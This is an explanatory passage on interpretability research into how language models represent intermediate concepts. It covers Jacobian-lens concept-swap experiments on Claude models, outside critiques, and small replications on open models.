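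By layer 5, the model had found the intermediate entity in all these cases. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activation at that layer with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it usually didn't, and this change coincided with the model's improvement on new two-hop questions. So layer 5 had developed a common representation of each entity, whichever fact had led to it.

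The difficulty was in using that representation. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers have found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced this last step almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, but the model has learned that fact only in its lower layers, which have already run.

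One fix was to train the upper layers on the missing facts, using activations instead of words as input. Another was to run the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could use facts learned for the first. The model with repeated layers answered 97 percent of two-hop questions correctly when only the second fact had not appeared in a two-hop question before, and 84 percent when neither fact had. With a Llama-style design, accuracy in the latter case was only 54 percent, so repeating the layers is an incomplete fix.

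Repeating the layers also made the model represent an entity similarly whether it was an input or an intermediate answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the entity's activation as an input at layer 1 with its activation as an intermediate answer at layer 5. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and −0.003 in the ordinary one. A probe trained on each layer of the ordinary model could find the entity in both, but the two representations pointed in almost unrelated directions, and the computation that looked up facts about the entity could use only one of them. The layer 5 representation therefore fails the strictest test for a concept's place, which requires different computations to use the same unit.

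## Swapping nameable concepts in the middle layers

Zhang and colleagues' transformer could infer an entity but not look up a second fact about it, because the lookup needed the entity to be represented by a different direction. Larger models can often do both. To find out what the middle layers of these models pass on, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They then swapped one word's direction for another's and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. Anthropic published their study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in July 2026. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers give each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth.

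The word "workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once, but the researchers take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an early layer as if it were the last one, which often fails because features change direction along the way. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the activation. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If a small increase in the third number of the residual stream at layer *l* raises the seventh number of the final stream by half as much, the entry in row 7 and column 3 is 0.5. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand passages of text:

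*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final(*q*) / ∂*h*ₗ(*p*),

where *p* is the token at which the stream changes, and *q* is the same token or any later one. The lens is then

lens(*h*ₗ) = *W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ),

where *W* is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for every token. If *J*ₗ left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in any one sentence. Strengthening "France" makes "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "French" more likely in a question about languages. Averaged over a thousand unrelated passages, these specific effects should mostly disappear and leave a general tendency to mention France.

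Each token *t* has a lens vector, *v*ₜ = *J*ₗᵀ*u*ₜ, where *u*ₜ is the token's row of *W*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that *v*ₜ is the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts.

Because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, any activation can be written as a weighted sum of lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore consider only sums of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. It resembles a sparse dictionary with one latent per token, whose directions come from the model's later layers. It is not a group of neurons or a flat subspace.

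### Replacing a spider with an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged "spider" for "ant". Let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for these words. The amounts of each in an activation *h* are *c* = *V*⁺*h*, where *V*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *V*, finds the combination of the two vectors that comes closest to *h*. The new activation is

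*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*),

where σ exchanges the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", it ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. After the swap, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Swaps also worked on words Claude was planning to write. Given "The soldier marched into the night," it continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned rhyme was already influencing the words before it. In another test, Claude was asked for the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Replacing the English words "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed its answer from the Chinese word for "big"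 to the Chinese word for "long".

The researchers then used 50 two-hop questions and picked each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The model's top answer changed to the one that fits the replacement in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. General damage to the model could cause wrong answers this often, but it would rarely produce the exact answer that fits the replacement.

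A swap could also succeed because the vector for "spider" contains some "8" and the vector for "ant" some "6", so that swapping them changes the answer directly. In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. The intermediate swap worked earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

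The lens vectors capture the part of a concept's representation that most affects the model's answer. For 90 two-hop questions, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that imply it. They split this into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part gave the expected new answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space values fixed, the success rate fell to 6 percent. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers turning it back into the nameable form.

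Claude can also work through several steps in order. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens, 21, 42 and 49 all began to rise after the first third of the model. The number 21 reached the top at about 71 percent of the model's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The order in the lens is weak evidence about causes by itself, but the researchers report that patching identified the same depths as important for the calculation.

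### One country, several questions

A concept is most fully localized if different computations use the same unit. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by making the same swap in different questions about a country. When they replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that the swap should have changed at most one of these answers if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

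The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question per category and 12 swaps per kind. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, month swaps sometimes, animal swaps rarely, and number swaps never.

With double-strength swaps, 101 of the 192 trials succeeded. Doubling the strength pushes both amounts past a simple exchange, so an activation with 3 units of "France" and none of "China" ends up with −3 of "France" and 6 of "China". The extra successes are therefore good evidence that the original swaps had the right direction but were too weak, and poorer evidence about what the model does at normal values.

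Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens beforehand. For number words, the model might calculate outside the J-space or represent small numbers along directions that don't match their names. Llama's use of circles in arithmetic shows that a number's working representation can look very different from a direction for its name. So the experiment shows that countries come close to being discrete, reusable concepts in Claude, but it gives no such evidence for small numbers.

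### Writing Spanish without "Spanish"

Claude seems to work out the language of a text once and reuse the answer for some tasks but not others. The researchers showed Claude passages without naming their language, then swapped the concept of that language for another at the tokens of the question that followed. The table shows one passage.

| Task | Original answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
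|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The passage in the last test contained a French sentence, which Claude still detected after the swap. Results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, though only some tasks used it. Reading a concept out of the activations therefore doesn't show that the model depends on it for the task. *J-Space*, an explainer on the study, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact.

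Claude's count of the characters in a line, which an earlier model represented along a curve, sometimes doesn't appear in the lens. When Claude only had to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, the lens showed almost no numbers, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Claude had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". Claude can therefore use a count without having it in nameable form, and produce the nameable form when a question requires it.

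To see how much depends on the J-space in general, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that any damage wouldn't come from blocking the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell close to zero. Multiple-choice exams, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding an answer in a passage were almost unaffected. Translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

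These results resemble Song and colleagues' finding that removing middle and late layers hurts written answers more than multiple-choice ones. Small errors can build up in a long answer, which might explain part of the damage to sonnets and summaries. But this can't easily explain the results on GSM8K math problems, where the removal hurt Claude much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Writing down an intermediate result apparently reduces the need to hold it in the activations.

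Most of what the layers represent lies outside the J-space. In any layer, the lens vectors explain at most 10 percent of the activations' variance beyond what random vectors would. Even at the depth with the most overlap, only about 15 percent of a sparse autoencoder's latents, excluding those that simply promote the next token, aligned with a few lens vectors. The rest were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as a latent for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

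The J-space also holds fewer separate ideas than it has active vectors (roughly 25). While Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words it had already read appeared in the lens at any comma in the middle layers combined, and only one or two appeared in a single layer. When the list was of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after Claude had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The animal vectors seem to represent the category together, so one vector doesn't always mean one concept.

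### From a mixture to one concept

If Claude represents countries as discrete concepts, it shouldn't treat a mixture of two countries as a third thing halfway between them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of two country names. They made the blend from the names' starting vectors,

(1 − α)*e*_B + α*e*_A,

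and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from the one for country B to the one for country A. A natural formula for this is

share = (*h* − *h*_B)·(*h*_A − *h*_B) / ‖*h*_A − *h*_B‖²,

which is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. This measure doesn't use the lens.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about 38 percent of the model's depth onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other at some threshold. At the most ambiguous mixture, the early layers mostly gave shares around 0.5. By the middle of the model, the J-space part of the activation clearly favoured one country or the other in most sentences, and the rest of the activation did so somewhat later. The average over many sentences could still be near 0.5, because some sentences favoured A and others B.

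This fits the experiment on the days of the week, in which moving an activation steadily around the circle produced stepwise changes in later layers. It is also the study's best evidence that concepts, at least those of countries, are either on or off. The change from smooth to sharp happened gradually across layers. The range of α over which the activation switched countries shrank steeply between about 21 and 42 percent of the way through the model. So several layers together produce the all-or-nothing result, in large part by sharpening a distinction that was already in the input.

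In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the cognitive neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind the study, say they think the study hasn't yet fully demonstrated all-or-nothing entry into the J-space. (The researchers added the mixture experiment after their first draft.) They propose showing a model images at gradually increasing contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond in proportion. Such images would be a more natural input than a blend of two starting vectors, which no ordinary text produces. Testing colours or temperatures would also be useful, since a model might keep those graded through all its layers.

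They also point out that the lens scores are "spiky", with a few words scoring far above the rest, as they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. Having one vector per word isn't enough to produce these spikes, since the scores in the first third of the model don't have them. But the same neurons carry the nameable concepts and everything else. Dehaene and Naccache contrast this with their theory of the brain, which predicts specialised cells. The J-space is therefore evidence for discrete concepts, but not for one neuron per concept.

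The same lens vector can also have different effects at different depths. In a test that follows one of their suggestions, Claude read a sentence that hinted at France and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" in late layers made Claude less likely to say it in both cases. Removing it between 38 and 54 percent of the model's depth hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when Claude had to name a different country, it said France about five times as often. "France" therefore has a recognisable direction in each of these layers, but no single layer accounts for all of the concept's effects.

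### What the lens can miss

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers made vectors for longer words by averaging activations just before Claude would say them, then adjusting for how activations usually vary. Using these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed Claude's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping only the first tokens of the names didn't work. This method sometimes shows the final answer too early, and it needs a list of words in advance, so it could still miss a concept that has no name.

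The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the list doesn't show which belongs to which. Similarly, adding a duck vector to a capybara vector doesn't show which animal is on top of the other.

In roughly the first third of the model, the lens produces mostly noise. Claude may not have formed nameable concepts there yet, or it may represent them in a way that an average over all the later layers can't capture. The mixture experiment found a change at this depth without using the lens, which is some reason to think the change is real. But a smooth response to mixtures doesn't mean the early layers contain no concepts.

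In the last layers, from about 92 percent of the way through, the lens mostly shows the next word. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to leaving these layers out. He argues that the lens measures readiness to say a word, so it is bound to find representations that support verbal report. If the last layers don't count, that should follow from a definition, but the researchers concede that they drew the boundary somewhat after the fact.

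Hoel also cites a third-party analysis of open models that compared how the lens vectors relate to one another at different depths. Sonnet 4.5 shows three distinct blocks of layers on this measure, but the open models showed no such clear pattern. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues themselves report more gradual transitions in some models, and say that sampling only some of the layers made the blocks look sharper.

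The criticism is strong against any claim that language models in general have three stages with clear borders, but it is weaker against the swap experiments. The vector for "China" is constructed to make the word "China" more likely, but nothing in its construction ensures that the model will then answer a question about capitals with "Beijing".

Another of the study's results does seem partly built into the method. For some layers, the next layer's neuron block amplified lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, which the researchers take as a sign that many parts of the model read them. However, the lens finds directions that strongly affect the final output, and directions that the next layer amplifies are more likely to do so. In Anthropic's collection of invited responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*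 (2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long raise a different doubt. In the original theory, information goes out to every one of a set of specialised modules, whereas they suggest that Claude may consist of many overlapping circuits, only some of which use the J-space.

### Small open models

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. An independent experimenter also ran a smaller version of the two-hop test on five open models. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model originally answered correctly.

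| Model | Correct out of 90 | Intermediate concept readable | Swap gave the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, before instruction training | 37 | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 |

In GPT-2, the lens could often read the intermediate concept, but none of the 22 swaps produced the new answer. If the true success rate were 40 percent, as in the Qwen3 models, the probability of all 22 failing would be about 1 in 76,000. GPT-2 may have reached its correct answers by shortcuts that didn't use the intermediate concept, or it may have used the concept in a form that the lens vectors don't match.

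The results suggest that a model can have usable nameable concepts without being very large or trained to follow instructions. It's hard to tell what else is required, because the two families differ in training data, design and tokens, no question was answered correctly by all five models, and some of the groups are very small.

### Why skipped layers can look unimportant

These results are hard to reconcile with Csordás and colleagues' conclusion from layer-skipping experiments that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mainly refines the next-token prediction. In Claude, the lens vectors behave like usable concepts from about 38 to 92 percent of the model's depth, a range mostly in the second half. Opus 4.5 seems to compute 42 from 21 well after the halfway point.

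Part of the explanation may be that Claude calculates in layers that Llama uses only to adjust its prediction. The tasks also differ. The layer-skipping experiments mostly used GSM8K problems, and Claude's J-space mattered less on those when the solution was written out. The difference in tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's depth score didn't rise with the number of hops in multi-hop questions either. But that score counts only effects on later tokens, so it could entirely miss a calculation like Opus's, which went through 21, 42 and 49 at the last token of the problem.

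The most interesting difference between the two studies is what they measured. Csordás and colleagues measured the relative size of the change in each later layer's contribution. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, which helps to catch rare effects but not small ones. Suppose that 25 equally strong, perpendicular lens vectors make up 10 percent of an activation's squared length. Each then makes up 0.4 percent of the squared length, so its length is √0.004, or about 6 percent, of the activation's. If skipping a layer changed a later contribution by only that much, the change would barely show up in their measure. Yet that 6 percent could determine whether the activation represents a spider or an ant.

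Lenses can also give a misleading impression of refinement. On a question whose hidden steps led from "color" to "Mars" to "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the model's depth onward, while the Jacobian lens still showed the earlier steps. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, it can predict an answer before the model has computed it. Someone using only the tuned lens could conclude that the later layers just increased the model's confidence in "red".

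Both descriptions could be right about different parts of the activation. Most of what the later layers add might refine the prediction, while a small part passes on new results that other layers use. That would also fit Claude's final layers, where the lens's output shifts to the next word. This explanation is an inference, since neither study measured both things in the same model.

One could test this reconciliation by fitting the Jacobian lens to Llama 3.1 70B and giving it problems like (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, without letting it write out the steps. If the lens showed the same sequence of numbers, the experimenter could skip the layers in the second half of the model where 21 first becomes strong, then measure both the overall change in later contributions and the change along the vector for 42. If the reconciliation is right, the overall change should be small but 42 should weaken sharply.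 Adding the vector for 21 back should restore 42, and adding the vector for 20 instead should lead to 40 and then 47. If 42 appeared just as strongly whichever number the experimenter added, the later layers would not be using the earlier result, and the refinement account would hold for these problems too.
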